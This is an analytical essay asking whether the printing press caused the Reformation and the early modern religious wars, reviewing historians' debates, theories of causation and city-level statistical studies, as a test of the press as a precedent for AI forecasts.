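# Did the printing press cause early modern upheavals, and what does the answer mean for AI forecasts?

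## The claim, the events and the possible meanings of "cause"

Around 1450 Johannes Gutenberg, a craftsman in the German city of Mainz, began to print with movable metal type. In 1517 Martin Luther, a monk and professor at Wittenberg, protested against abuses in the Catholic Church, and within a few decades much of northern Europe had left that church for new Protestant ones. Historians call this break the Reformation. Long wars followed, many of them between Catholics and Protestants. The last major religious war in Germany ended in 1648.

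A popular story links these facts as causes and effects. In it, the press made ideas cheaper to spread, those ideas split the church, and the split led to more than a century of religious war. In the World Economic Forum's version (2017), the Reformation became "a bitter battle played out via mass communication" and triggered the Thirty Years' War. A summary for school students by van der Crabben (2026), *AP European History Unit 2*, starts with Luther's challenge spreading by the printing press and ends with the religious unity of the West in pieces by 1648. The story matters to people who forecast the effects of AI because the press is a favourite precedent for a machine that lowers the cost of information. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024), for instance, presents the Gutenberg period as a source of guideposts. If printing did not bring on the wars, a forecast of upheaval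 from AI loses one of its main historical supports.

Taken apart, the story contains four claims:

1. Printing made text much cheaper and more plentiful.
2. Cheap text let Luther's protest spread and survive when it would otherwise have failed.
3. The division of the church led to wars that would not otherwise have broken out.
4. Religious hatred, kept hot by print, made those wars as long and deadly as they were.

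Hardly anyone disputes that printing made text cheap, but good evidence for this, or even for the claim that printers helped Luther, doesn't show that religion caused the Thirty Years' War. A reader could accept everything about the pamphlets and still think that princes fought over power and land. Uncertainty also compounds when each claim depends on the earlier ones. Someone who gave each of the last three claims a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole story about a 34% chance.

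### The events in order

The table lists the main events alongside a cold phase that Zhang and colleagues date to 1560–1660 in a statistical study of climate and war.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1450 | Gutenberg prints with movable type at Mainz |
| 1517 | Luther circulates his Ninety-five Theses |
| 1524–26 | German Peasants' War, a series of linked uprisings across most of Germany |
| 1546–47 | Schmalkaldic War, in which the Catholic emperor Charles V defeats an alliance of Protestant princes and cities |
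| 1560–1660 | Cold phase, in Zhang and colleagues' dating |
| 1562–98 | French Wars of Religion, between Catholics and Protestants |
| 1568–1648 | Dutch revolt against Spain, also called the Eighty Years' War |
| 1618–48 | Thirty Years' War, which began in the Holy Roman Empire and drew in much of Europe |
| From 1642 | English civil wars between king and Parliament |

Sixty-seven years separate Gutenberg from Luther, and another 101 separate Luther from the Thirty Years' War. Delays that long do not refute the claim that printing caused the upheavals, but they leave plenty of time for other causes to intervene. The cold phase cannot explain the Peasants' War or the Schmalkaldic War, which both ended before it began, but the four long conflicts at the bottom of the table all started during it. By then Europe had printing, religious division and a colder climate, so we cannot tell from the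 order of events which of the three mattered.

### Presses, doctrines and harvests

To make type, a craftsman first cut each letter on a steel punch, struck the punch into softer metal to make a mould, and cast as many copies of the letter as the shop needed, as Bagchi explains in *Printing, Propaganda, and Public Opinion*. Compositors arranged the letters into pages and locked them in a metal frame. One pressman dabbed ink on the type with leather balls. Another folded damp paper over it, rolled the bed under the press and pulled a bar, which turned a screw and drove a heavy block onto the sheet. *Before Control-P* (Library of Congress, 2025) puts the pace at roughly 250 sheets an hour, and pressmen at the end of the eighteenth century were no faster, according to History of Information.

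Printing saved labour because the type had to be set only once, however many copies were made. Each further copy needed only paper, ink and a few seconds of work, whereas a scribe had to write out every copy in full. An eight-page pamphlet could be a single sheet, printed on both sides and folded twice. At the Library of Congress's pace, one press could print 750 of them in six hours. The copies didn't have to be carted across Germany, because a printer in another city could reset the text from a single copy and have it on the streets in two days, as the historian Andrew Pettegree notes in *Print and the Reformation* (2017).

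How far book prices fell depends on the period and the measure. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar, in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), estimates that they fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Dittmar and Seabold, writing for the LSE in 2019, found that prices fell by 2.4% a year for over a century, or 1.7% after allowing for changes in the content and make-up of books. Over a hundred years, that is a fall of about 91% or 82%, so the estimates roughly agree. New kinds of product, such as the Reformation pamphlet, were perhaps a bigger change than cheaper versions of the medieval book. The economic historian Qiyi Zhao, in *Technological Change and the Market for Books*, argues that the economics of printing favoured shorter and simpler books for poorer, less educated buyers, which hand-copying could never have made worthwhile.

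The quarrel in the pamphlets began with indulgences, which were remissions of punishment for sin that the church granted in return for a pious act, often a donation. The objection to this trade rested on a disagreement about how God saves people. Luther taught that salvation comes through faith alone, while Catholic doctrine also gave a role to good works and to the sacraments that priests administered. Protestants treated the Bible as the final authority, while Catholics set the tradition and teaching of the church beside it. *Printing and Protestants*, by the economist Jared Rubin (2012), lists more worldly complaints from the reformers, including relic cults, the legal privileges of clergy, priests' concubines and the sale of church offices. Protestants also disagreed among themselves, and Luther differed with Huldrych Zwingli, the reformer of Zürich, on many points of doctrine. Rulers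 could not stay out of these disputes, because whoever decided the doctrine also decided who controlled church property and which subjects counted as loyal. Practising a faith other than the official one could be treason, punishable by death, as the Newberry Library's *Religious Wars in Early Modern Europe* recounts of Catholics in Elizabethan England.

Weather matters to the argument because it affected the harvest of grain, the staple food of most Europeans. Wheat and rye need a certain total amount of warmth over the growing season to ripen. A cold spring or cool summer delays the harvest, pushing it towards the autumn rains and first frosts. Cool summers are often wet too, and rain flattens the stalks and rots the ears. On high or northern land the grain may not ripen at all. Around the Mediterranean, drought was usually the greater danger. Low yields made every loss worse. Suppose a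 farmer reaped four grains for each one sown, a plausible return for the time, and kept one for seed. A bad summer that cut the harvest by a quarter, to three grains, would cut the food left over by a third, from three grains to two. Bread prices could then rise by more than the harvest had fallen, because families cut almost all their other spending before they bought less food.

According to the climate explanation of the upheavals, cold years brought hunger and expensive bread, and hungry people and governments short of revenue were more willing to fight. A related explanation puts more weight on resources in general, especially on population growth and on rulers who taxed their growing populations more heavily to pay for armies. On Bagchi's figures, Germany's population grew from around 10 million in 1470 to perhaps 20 million in 1600. Both explanations work without the printing press,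 but they don't rule out that it also played a part.

### Four outcomes under one word

"Upheaval" can mean religious change, the outbreak of war, the deadliness of war, or widespread revolt and the collapse of states. These did not always happen together. England broke with Rome under Henry VIII in the 1530s, but its civil wars began about a century later, so a theory that explains its change of religion does not by itself explain the wars.

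Why a war was so deadly is also a separate question from why it began. Soldiers in the religious wars killed civilians directly, but Newberry Library adds that many others died of hunger or disease after armies had raided their land and food. So a war could begin over religion, while bad harvests and unpaid troops caused much of its death toll. Cold weather might have caused many of the deaths in the Thirty Years' War even if it didn't start the war.

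The collapse of a state need not result from war, either. Lawrence Stone, a historian of the English Revolution, thought the outbreak of the English war was fairly easy to explain, but was puzzled by why Crown, Court, army and bishops had collapsed two years earlier (quoted in Resolute Reader, 2016). According to a College of Charleston page on the debate, Stone held that the fall of the government caused the war, not the other way round. The German Peasants' War is a different case, a mass revolt in the first years of the Reformation. Luther rejected the rebels' grievances, so it would be hasty to classify even that revolt as religious.

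### What "cause" can mean

A necessary cause is one the effect cannot happen without, and a sufficient cause guarantees the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of a locked front door. Using the key is necessary to open the door without violence, but it is not sufficient if someone has also bolted the door from inside.

Few causes in history or everyday life meet either standard. *Causes and Conditions*, by the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), gives the example of a house fire that investigators blame on an electrical short-circuit. They mean that the short-circuit, inflammable material nearby and the lack of a good sprinkler were together enough to cause the fire, and that the other two conditions would not have been enough without the short-circuit. They do not mean that the short-circuit was necessary, since an overturned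 oil stove could also have burned the house, or that it was sufficient on its own, since the fire depended on the other two conditions as well.

Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. Let A be the short-circuit, X the other conditions that had to accompany it, and Y every other combination that would have started a fire. The house burns if and only if (A and X) or Y holds, and neither A nor X is enough alone. On this account, saying that A caused the fire usually means that A is at least an INUS condition, that A and X were both present, and that Y was absent. The absence of Y is easy to forget in history. Showing that printing was present and could have contributed to a war does not establish that it caused the war if a disputed throne and an empty treasury were also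 present and would have produced the same war without it.

Three looser terms fit the same account. An *enabling condition*, like the inflammable material, makes an outcome possible or more likely without bringing it about. A *trigger* is the event that sets it off at a particular moment. *Tocqueville on 1789* (2006) sets out a scheme of this sort that Stone used for England: preconditions from 1529 to 1629 made a political breakdown possible, precipitants from 1629 to 1639 made it probable, and triggers between 1640 and 1642 made it certain. *Counterfactual dependence* means that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. This is narrower than necessity in general, because a particular fire may well not have occurred without a particular short-circuit, even though house fires can start in other ways. An effect can also fail to depend on the cause that produced it. If a stove was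 about to tip over in the next room, the house would have burned even without the short-circuit.

Given these distinctions, an old dispute about print is partly about words. The historian Bernd Moeller coined the slogan "without printing, no Reformation", meaning that print was necessary. The historian A. G. Dickens mocked the belief that print was sufficient as "Justification by Print Alone", a joke on Luther's doctrine that faith alone justifies. Bagchi sets the two phrases on opposite sides, but both men can be right, because print could have been necessary without being sufficient.

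Print was not sufficient to cause the Reformation. Presses ran for almost seventy years before Luther without producing one, and Pettegree points out that for most of that time the Catholic Church was the printers' most dependable customer. The serious claim is that print was an INUS condition. On this view, print, resentment of the clergy, preachers willing to take up Luther's ideas and rulers willing to protect them were together enough to cause the Reformation, and the other three would not have been enough without print.

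Even that claim can be right for one question and useless for another. Mackie noticed that "What causes influenza?" can mean why people catch it at all, or why only some of those exposed to the virus fall ill. The virus explains only the first. Similarly, print is a strong candidate for explaining why Luther's protest spread when those of earlier heretics had been contained, since Luther had it and they did not. It is a poor candidate for explaining why Strasbourg became Protestant while Cologne stayed Catholic, because both cities were, according to Rubin, among the early centres of printing in the Empire.

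## What historians found about print and the Reformation

Elizabeth Eisenstein did more than any other historian to make the case that print explains why Luther's protest spread further than those of earlier heretics, such as John Wycliffe in fourteenth-century England and Jan Hus in Bohemia a generation later. In *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968), she described her first ideas on the subject as "possibly unfounded and certainly still shaky". Over the next decade she developed them into a two-volume book, *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), which historians of print have built on or disputed ever since.

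### Eisenstein's argument

Eisenstein was less interested in Gutenberg's workshop than in the next fifty years, when printers set up in every major centre in Europe. By her figures, a hard-working copyist produced about two books a year. The American Interest (2017) reports that the 55 scribes a Florentine bookseller hired for Cosimo de' Medici made 200 books in two years, so her figure seems about right. At two books a year, one copyist would have needed a century to match a small printed edition of 200 copies.

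The first consequence was wider dissemination, which Eisenstein thought historians had described too vaguely. One text could now reach many scattered readers, and one reader could afford many texts and notice where they disagreed. This didn't make everyone broad-minded. A household could fill its shelf with catechisms, tracts and Bibles and read nothing else, and printers sold occult lore (and, later, guides to witch-hunting) as readily as scholarship. After Gutenberg, a religious reformer could set about putting a Bible into every layman's hands, which Wycliffe and Hus could only hope to do. He no longer needed a religious order to copy and teach his books, or a pope to approve the order, but he did need printers and a prince willing to protect them.

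Print also standardised texts. Every copyist made different mistakes, but all the readers of a printed edition had the same words on the same page, including any mistakes. The printers of a 1631 English Bible paid a fine for leaving the "not" out of the commandment against adultery. A scholar who spotted an error could also use print to send the correction to everyone who owned the book. Once editors could correct the Bible this way, churchmen had to decide whether grammarians and lay scholars had the right to judge God's words. Eisenstein thought such decisions helped to polarise the church.

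She ranked a third effect, preservation, as possibly the most important. Manuscripts wore out, burned, or gained errors each time they were copied, while several hundred printed copies in different towns were hard to lose. In earlier centuries people had set religious boundaries, removed them and set them again. After printing, she argued, the condemnation of a heresy or the excommunication of a king had more lasting effects. The Catholic writer Johann Cochlaeus had made a similar point in 1533. He warned that a heretical book could corrupt an unwary reader fifty years later, just as the writings of Wycliffe and Hus had corrupted Luther (the passage is in Bagchi). His example somewhat weakens the argument, because Wycliffe and Hus both died before Gutenberg printed anything, so their ideas had lasted for decades without a press.

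Eisenstein also thought that printing helped cause the religious quarrel. Indulgences were the first dated products of the press, and mass production made the trade in them much larger than scribes could have supplied. Printers also took over the copying of books from monks, which made the monks look more like the idle parasites of Protestant satire.

All this makes a strong case that print mattered, but Eisenstein called the press *an* agent of change, not the only one. The title of her chapter on the Reformation includes the phrase "resetting the stage", which is close to calling print an enabling condition. She also didn't think that printing simply set Christians against each other. Printers in Calvinist Geneva secretly supplied Catholic France, and one Antwerp firm worked for Philip II of Spain while also serving Dutch Calvinists and Jewish communities. Such firms profited from religious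 peace. So even her account supports the second claim in the popular story, that print helped Luther, much better than the third, that the split then produced wars.

### Was the press so powerful, or so reliable?

In *The Coming of the Book* (1958), the French historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin agreed that printed books profoundly changed habits of thought, but they dismissed as a "ridiculous thesis" the idea that the Reformation was the child of the press. They also doubted that printing had sped up the adoption of new theories, since early printers mostly reissued old texts. Copernicus's 1543 book on the motion of the planets, for example, had no second edition until 1566. Eisenstein replied that in 1551 an astronomer had issued widely used tables based on Copernicus. Her point is a good one and applies to Luther too, since a work can spread through other people's books without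 having many editions of its own.

The work of the early printers nonetheless supports Febvre and Martin's picture of a conservative trade. By Pettegree's count, about half of everything published between 1450 and 1520 was biblical texts, sermons, service books and devotional tracts. When the church launched a great indulgence in 1515 to pay for St Peter's in Rome, leading printers in Leipzig, Augsburg, Basel and Nuremberg competed for the work. Four years later the same printers were using the same machines to print Luther, because he sold better.

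Adrian Johns raised a different objection in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), denying that standardisation and preservation came automatically with the press. He studied the English book trade, where piracy was common and buyers could not be sure a book contained what its author had written. History News Network reports that he pointed to pirate editions of *Hamlet*. In his view, people came to trust print because guilds, booksellers and learned societies worked for generations to make it trustworthy.

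Luther's experience fits Johns rather well, because he had to build trust in his printed works himself. In 1524 he started to mark his authorised editions with woodcut emblems that were hard to copy. The next year he complained that printers stole his sermons and rushed them out with so many words missing or misplaced that he no longer recognised them.

The two historians debated the question in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. Eisenstein (2002), in *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*, stood by her claim that printing had caused a revolution in communication. Johns (2002), in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*, replied that historians should ask how people had shaped printing instead of treating its qualities as built in. Neither persuaded the other, and Eisenstein reaffirmed her thesis in an essay for a later edition of her abridged book. Some of the disagreement was about emphasis.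 *Pens and Heads*, in the *London Review of Books*, observed that Eisenstein had been less insistent than Johns's criticisms might suggest. In 1968 she had already allowed that early printers perhaps could not produce "standard" editions in the modern sense, but she was comparing their books with manuscripts, which were even less uniform.

Who was right about the accuracy of printed texts probably doesn't matter much for the Reformation. An astronomer needs every number in a table to be correct, but a pamphlet calling the pope Antichrist could still persuade readers if the compositor had dropped a line. Luther needed volume and speed from the press in his first few years, and the evidence that it provided them is much better.

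### Luther and his printers

Luther wrote the Ninety-five Theses in Latin, and within two months a German version was printed in Nuremberg without his knowledge. In a March 1518 letter to a friend in Nuremberg, reproduced in First Things' *The Typographical Reformation*, he said that he had meant only to consult a few neighbours, and that printing was not the best way to instruct the public. Printers in Wittenberg, Leipzig, Nuremberg, Landshut and Basel had already issued writings of his before the end of 1517, according to Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, and papal theologians in Rome were examining the theses in January 1518.

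In the three years after the theses, Luther published 65 original works, many in German and about half under eight pages long. By the time he appeared before the emperor at Worms in April 1521, printers had produced 615 editions of his writings. A. G. Dickens estimated that thirty of Luther's publications sold well over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. That older estimate now looks low, because even at 1,000 copies an edition, 615 editions would come to more than 600,000.

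Printers kept publishing Luther after the Edict of Worms outlawed him and his books. The historian Mark Edwards counted 275 editions of Luther's works for 1520 and 390 for 1523. He also counted German-language printings by author from 1518 to 1525, and found 1,465 for Luther. Andreas Karlstadt, Luther's colleague at Wittenberg and the next most popular Protestant author, had 125, and the seventeen writers who followed Luther on the list had 803 between them.

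Pettegree's history of the Wittenberg printing trade is the best evidence on whether the technology or the demand came first. Wittenberg was a small university town far from the main trade routes, and its first printer arrived only in 1502. Over the next fifteen years its printers produced 123 books, about eight a year, and the professors sent their more ambitious works to Leipzig. Between 1517 and 1546 Wittenberg's printers produced at least 2,721 works, about ninety a year, and some three million copies in all. A third of these works were by Luther and another fifth by his colleagues and followers. The town had a press for fifteen years before the boom, so the press alone cannot explain it.

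Luther also worked to improve the printing of his books. Wittenberg's only printer in 1519, Johann Rhau-Grunenberg, was loyal but slow and his work was crude. Luther invited Melchior Lotter of Leipzig, who had printed both the confessors' manual for the St Peter's indulgence and the first Catholic attack on Luther. Lotter saw that he could make money in Wittenberg and sent his son with a set of better typefaces. The court painter Lucas Cranach then redesigned the pamphlets. Earlier printers had framed their titles with separate decorative strips, but Cranach cut the whole border as a single woodcut, with a blank panel in the middle where the printer could set any title. Luther's name and the word "Wittenberg" stood out, and a customer could recognise his pamphlets across a bookstall. Printers elsewhere copied the design, sometimes so closely that Pettegree calls the results counterfeits.

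### From editions to readers

Hans-Joachim Köhler, who led a project at Tübingen to catalogue the pamphlets, estimated that printers produced some ten million copies in 1518–30. Edwards put the number for the early 1520s at about six million. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Edwards started from Köhler's data, as Boettcher notes in a review of his book.

Nobody counted the copies at the time, so historians multiply an estimate of the number of editions by a guess at the average print run. Zhao cites estimates of at least 10,000 pamphlet editions between 1500 and 1530, averaging 1,250 or more copies each, which would make at least 12.5 million copies. Eisenstein's range for early printed books was 200 to 1,000 copies per edition, and at 200 the same editions would make only two million. Popular pamphlets probably had longer runs than learned books, so the higher figures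 are more plausible. Still, the estimate of "ten million" could be wrong by a wide margin. The growth in editions is more certain. The number of German-language editions quadrupled between 1518 and 1520, then almost doubled again by 1524.

Counts of pamphlet editions are too low because readers passed pamphlets around unbound until they fell apart. Many editions survive in only one or two copies, so others must have vanished altogether. Luther's share of the count may be too high, because later collectors kept works by famous authors and threw away those by obscure ones. Bagchi warns that the apparent unpopularity of Catholic authors could also partly reflect what collectors chose to keep. About half of the surviving pamphlets lack some information about the author, printer, place or date, so cataloguers must often identify the printer from typefaces and decorations.

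The catalogues best show how quickly Luther's works spread. In Köhler's sample of about 5,000 editions, Zhao found 904 by Luther, printed in 31 cities. Almost half came from presses more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg, roughly the distance to Cologne or Augsburg. Most titles printed in several cities had editions both inside and outside that radius, and 83% of these appeared in both zones in the same calendar year. The average gap was about a month. But the first printing in a place gives only the latest possible date for the arrival of Luther's ideas there. The earliest English publication about Luther in the main catalogue is a sermon against him from 1521. A bishop preached it in English, so his listeners had probably already heard of Luther.

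People could own a pamphlet without reading it or agreeing with it. Lieven de Zomere, a baker in Ghent, said that he owned many books by Luther, but he took one to a local cleric to have it read to him. Pettegree suggests that people like de Zomere bought pamphlets partly for the excitement of illicit ideas. Bagchi suggests instead that the baker needed the cleric's help because he could read Dutch but not Latin. The pamphlets are also poor evidence of what ordinary people thought. About thirty appeared under the names of self-styled peasants, and the historian Miriam Chrisman concluded that educated clergymen had written them.

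Low literacy is the biggest difficulty for any account built on print. Bagchi gives estimates of between 5% and 10% for the whole Empire. Edwards thought these must be too low, because six million pamphlets for twelve million people worked out at twenty for each person who could read. But that figure implies only 300,000 readers, or 2.5% of the population. Each reader would have had ten pamphlets at 5% literacy and five at 10%. Five pamphlets over several years of furious public argument is not so surprising, so the number of pamphlets is not a strong reason to raise the literacy estimates. The difficulty is also smaller because readers were concentrated in towns. The American Interest puts male literacy in several major European cities at 30–40%.

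### Preachers, pictures and taverns

Robert Scribner, an Australian historian, drew a more radical conclusion from the literacy figures. If most Germans could not read, most must have learned about the Reformation some other way. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Spreading the word* describes how Scribner looked for it in images, songs, plays, festivals, and preaching in streets and taverns. On this view, print was a secondary channel, and historians had overrated it because libraries preserve printed texts but not conversations.

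Other historians have since described how print worked together with these other channels. A pedlar might sing a summary of the pamphlet he was selling, and many pamphlets began as sermons. In Basel, people apparently preached from books in pubs. Nieden (2012), in *The Wittenberg Reformation as a Media Event*, uses the German image of a musical score in which print has the central part and speech, performance and pictures have others. History Today's *Popular Propaganda for the German Reformation* notes that poor reading ability was no great barrier where reading aloud was common. It is less clear how common reading aloud was. Pettegree doubts that it happened widely, because literate and illiterate people did not mix so easily.

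Pictures alone could not convey the reformers' message either. Scribner thought that Protestant woodcuts succeeded at mocking the pope but mostly failed to teach anything positive. Köhler's figures are evidence against this, at least for what printers offered. Of 519 illustrated title pages from 1501 to 1530, more than 40% helped to explain the contents and only 16% were polemical. But many images made little sense to someone who could not read the words or had not heard the Bible story. One woodcut of 1525 shows an ass carrying Tyranny, Usury and Hypocrisy. Viewers would realise that the ass is the hero only if they knew the story of Balaam, whose ass saw an angel that he had missed.

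Preachers were probably the strongest link between print and people who could not read. Scribner collected biographies of 176 Protestant preachers active in Germany up to about 1550. Three-quarters had been to university, yet more than 40% came from artisan families or from the urban or rural poor. Such people could read Luther and then explain him to congregations whose lives they understood. This answers the objection that too few people could read for print to matter, but it also weakens the claim that print was indispensable, because scribes could have supplied a few hundred preachers with short texts, if more slowly. Scribes could not have supplied the much larger public of townspeople who bought pamphlets, and that public made it dangerous for a city council or a prince to silence the preachers. Print therefore seems close to necessary for a movement as fast and wide as Luther's, but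 it is harder to say that no Reformation of any kind could have happened without it.

### The Catholic presses

Catholics had the same presses as the Reformers and had used them earlier, including for the indulgence trade. The court of Emperor Maximilian I was already printing broadsheets as propaganda in the 1490s. When a child was born with two heads in 1495, the emperor's publicists presented it as a good omen for his dynasty, whose emblem was a double-headed eagle. The authorities also saw early that print could be dangerous, and Cologne began to censor printed books in 1487, according to the University of Oregon's *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?*.

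After 1517, Protestants printed far more than Catholics. The cartographer Gabriel Moss and the historian Greta Kroeker (2025) mapped the centres of Lutheran and Catholic printing. Their maps show the gap between the two sides, which was especially wide in German, the language most readers understood. The maps use figures that Edwards published in 1994, so they show where the printing took place but don't independently test his counts. Chrisman found a similar imbalance among 94 lay pamphleteers, only three of whom were identifiably Catholic.

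Genre was part of the problem for Luther's opponents. They used many of the same forms as he did but relied much more on treatises and formal disputations, which suited theologians better than ordinary buyers. They could be quick when they competed directly. Hieronymus Emser of Dresden answered Luther's German New Testament of 1522 with a rival version that removed Luther's marginal notes. Catholic rulers could also punish printers. Duke Georg of Saxony had the Nuremberg printer Hans Hergot executed in 1527 over a pamphlet that described a society with communal property. Luther had also pursued Hergot, for selling falsified copies of his New Testament.

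Later in the century Catholics used cheap print as aggressively as anyone. In 1589, during the French Wars of Religion, the Paris official Pierre de L'Estoile collected 300 tracts from the streets, when militant Catholics were denouncing their own king as too soft on Protestants. Germany in the 1520s, where Protestants dominated the presses and Catholics struggled to reply, may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of Europe. Pettegree and Hall (2004), in *The Reformation and the Book*, questioned whether assumptions from the German case hold elsewhere, and the same doubt applies to any general theory that print favours rebels.

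### Paper, post and newspapers

The press was only one of several changes in how information moved. Paper had begun to replace scarcer parchment by the early fifteenth century, and cheap printing would have been impossible without it. Eisenstein disagreed with historians who thought paper mills had a similar effect to the press. She argued that paper made letters cheaper and let more people write out their own books, but that output could grow only slowly because a professional scribe still needed almost a year to copy two volumes. Transport had also improved. The opening of the St Gotthard Pass in the thirteenth century cut the cost of carrying goods between Italy and Germany, and merchants took books along the same roads to the fairs.

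From 1490 the Taxis family organised relays of riders for the Habsburgs, and their routes grew into a regular post that private customers could use. News now arrived on a schedule, and scribes sold handwritten newsletters summarising it. Around 1605 Johann Carolus, who sold such newsletters in Strasbourg, began printing his, and historians usually count the result as the first newspaper. Bagchi places Luther's pamphlets early in a communications revolution that lasted for centuries and included both the post and the newspaper.

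The Reformation and the Thirty Years' War began under different media systems. In 1517 a printer in Basel reprinted whatever pamphlet a traveller happened to bring. When the war began in 1618, subscribers in several German cities could follow it in print every week. Blaming "the printing press" for both, as the popular story does, means also blaming a century and a half of changes in roads, postal contracts and reading habits.

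Long-run totals of book production also fit the story poorly. The American Interest reports estimates by the economic historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden that Europe produced about 12.6 million books between 1454 and 1500, 200 million between 1601 and 1650, and nearly 650 million between 1751 and 1800. If the quantity of print had driven religious war, the late eighteenth century should have been the worst period, but Europe's great religious wars were long over by then. Cheap print may have been most dangerous when it was new, before readers and governments learned to live with it. That could explain the upheavals of the 1520s, but the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, when Europeans had been living with the press for more than 160 years.

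## City-by-city statistics on presses and Protestantism

Over the past fifteen years, economists have compared cities that had a press when Luther's ideas reached them with cities that did not, to see whether the press made a difference. The Holy Roman Empire suits this comparison, as Cantoni points out in *Adopting a new religion* (2012). It was a loose confederation of hundreds of principalities, church territories and city-states that chose between the old church and the new one within a fairly short time.

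### Where the printers went

Rubin's data cover 756 cities in western and central Europe, of which 178 had a press by 1500. In 1600, 29.8% of the cities with an early press were Protestant, compared with 35.1% of the cities without one. The raw correlation is therefore slightly negative, the opposite of what the popular story predicts. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five even if presses made no difference.

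The comparison misleads because printers chose where to work, and the cities they chose already differed from the others in ways that affected their religion. Economists call this a selection problem. Printers went where they had customers, which meant big cities, university towns and places where a bishop's staff needed service books and indulgences. Among otherwise similar cities in Rubin's data, having a university raised the chance of an early press by about 40 percentage points, and having a bishop raised it by 18 to 28 points. In these cities, many people also earned their living from the Catholic Church and had good reason to defend it. A press might have helped the Protestants in a cathedral city without helping them enough to win, and in a simple count that city would be evidence against the press.

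Differences between countries also distort the count. Printing spread early in Italy, where every city in the data stayed Catholic. In the German-speaking lands, by contrast, six of the ten busiest printing cities of the 1490s had turned Protestant by 1530, compared with only about a third of all cities there. But those ten were mostly large, rich and self-governing. Those traits could make this comparison overstate the press's effect, much as differences between countries make the European one understate it.

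The usual remedy is regression, which in effect compares cities that are alike in everything the researcher has measured. Rubin measured population, access to water, the size of nearby markets, and distance from Wittenberg and from Zwingli's Zürich. He also recorded whether each city had a university or a bishop, whether it belonged to the Hanseatic League of trading towns, and whether it was a free imperial city, which answered directly to the emperor rather than to a prince. He allowed for differences between regions as well. The table gives his estimates of how much more likely a city with an early press was to be Protestant, in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce an estimate that far from zero less than 5% of the time.

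| Method | 1530 | 1560 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | −5.3 |
| Controls for population and free-city status only | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| All controls | 0.1 | 9.4* | 11.0* |
| All controls, with distance from Mainz as instrument | 52.1* | 43.6* | 28.7* |

With all the controls included, cities with a press were modestly more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 1600, but not in 1530. Rubin recognised that this timing is the reverse of what we would expect if printers helped Luther mainly by spreading his message, because presses should then have mattered most when the message was new.

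### How an instrument is meant to help

Controls can only adjust for factors that were recorded. We don't know, for example, how many people in each city could read in 1450. Literacy probably attracted printers, and it may also have slowed the Reformation, since many literate people were churchmen. Researchers can get around such gaps with an instrumental variable, which is something that made some cities more likely to get a press but had no other connection with their religion. Rubin used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had his press.

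To illustrate the method with made-up numbers, suppose that 60% of cities near Mainz have a press and 36% turn Protestant, while 40% of cities far away have a press and 30% turn Protestant. If being near Mainz affects religion only through the press, the 20-point gap in presses produced the 6-point gap in conversion, so having a press raises a city's chance of conversion by 6 ÷ 20, or 30 percentage points. This calculation doesn't require data on literacy, as long as literacy was no higher or lower near Mainz than elsewhere.

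This method can go wrong because dividing by 20% multiplies any error by five. If the near cities were 2 points more Protestant for some reason unrelated to presses, the true effect of a press would be 20 points, but the researcher would still report 30. The method assumes that there is no such reason. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction, and no statistical test can prove it.

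Dittmar had already used distance from Mainz in his 2011 study of printing and city growth, and the historical case for using it is reasonable. Durable type required a particular mix of metals, which Gutenberg's circle kept secret, and the earliest known published account of how to cast it dates from 1540. In the first decades of printing, a city that wanted a press usually had to wait for someone trained in an existing shop to move there. In Rubin's regressions, a city twice as far from Mainz as another was about 13 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500. He also checked other traits that might have affected religion, and found that cities near Mainz were no more likely than similar cities elsewhere to have a bishop, to be free imperial cities or to be growing quickly.

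The last row of the table shows the results with this instrument, from Rubin's 2012 working paper. In the version published in 2014, Rubin states the result more cautiously, as at least 29 points by 1600. He attributes the decline over the century to politics becoming more important, presses reaching more cities and the Catholic recovery.

These effects are very large, and the jump from 0.1 to 52.1 for 1530 is somewhat suspicious. Rubin argues that bishops and universities attracted presses and also held back the Reformation, especially at first, so the ordinary comparison hid the effect of the press. He is probably right about the direction of the bias, but even after he controlled for bishops and universities, the remaining bias would have had to hide almost all of a 52-point effect.

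The figure for 1600 is less certain than "at least 29" suggests. Its margin of error in the working paper runs from about 1 point to 56. Rubin's test found no reliable difference for 1600 between the estimate with the instrument and the ordinary one, so we can't really tell from the data whether 11 or 29 is nearer the truth. A different estimation method, which he reports in a footnote, gave no significant effect for 1600. Because of the multiplication described above, the 28.7 points also depend on quite a small difference in conversion. A city twice as far from Mainz was only about 4 points less likely to be Protestant.

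Rubin writes that his paper "by no means suggests" that the press was the only cause of the Reformation, and he gives the Ottoman threat to the Habsburgs as another factor. He also describes his estimate as a net effect, because the Catholic Church used the press too and may have kept some cities Catholic that way.

### Rome as a cause of Protestantism

Economists often used distance from a birthplace as an instrument before Rubin did. In 2009, Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann used distance from Wittenberg to predict which parts of Prussia were Protestant, in order to study the effect of Protestantism on literacy and wealth. Zhao doubted that such distances measured what economists thought they did, since printers far from Wittenberg had issued Luther's pamphlets about as early as those nearby. That makes it unclear why distance from Wittenberg would predict which places became Protestant.

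One of Cantoni's regressions used distance from Wittenberg, among other variables, to predict which German cities were Protestant by 1600. Zhao ran a placebo test on it, replacing Wittenberg with 25 other places, one at a time. These included places with a part in Reformation history, such as Worms and Augsburg, and places with none, such as an arbitrary point in the Black Forest and Trier, chosen because Karl Marx was born there. Distance significantly predicted Protestantism for 24 of the 25 places, and in all 24 cases nearer cities were more likely to be Protestant.

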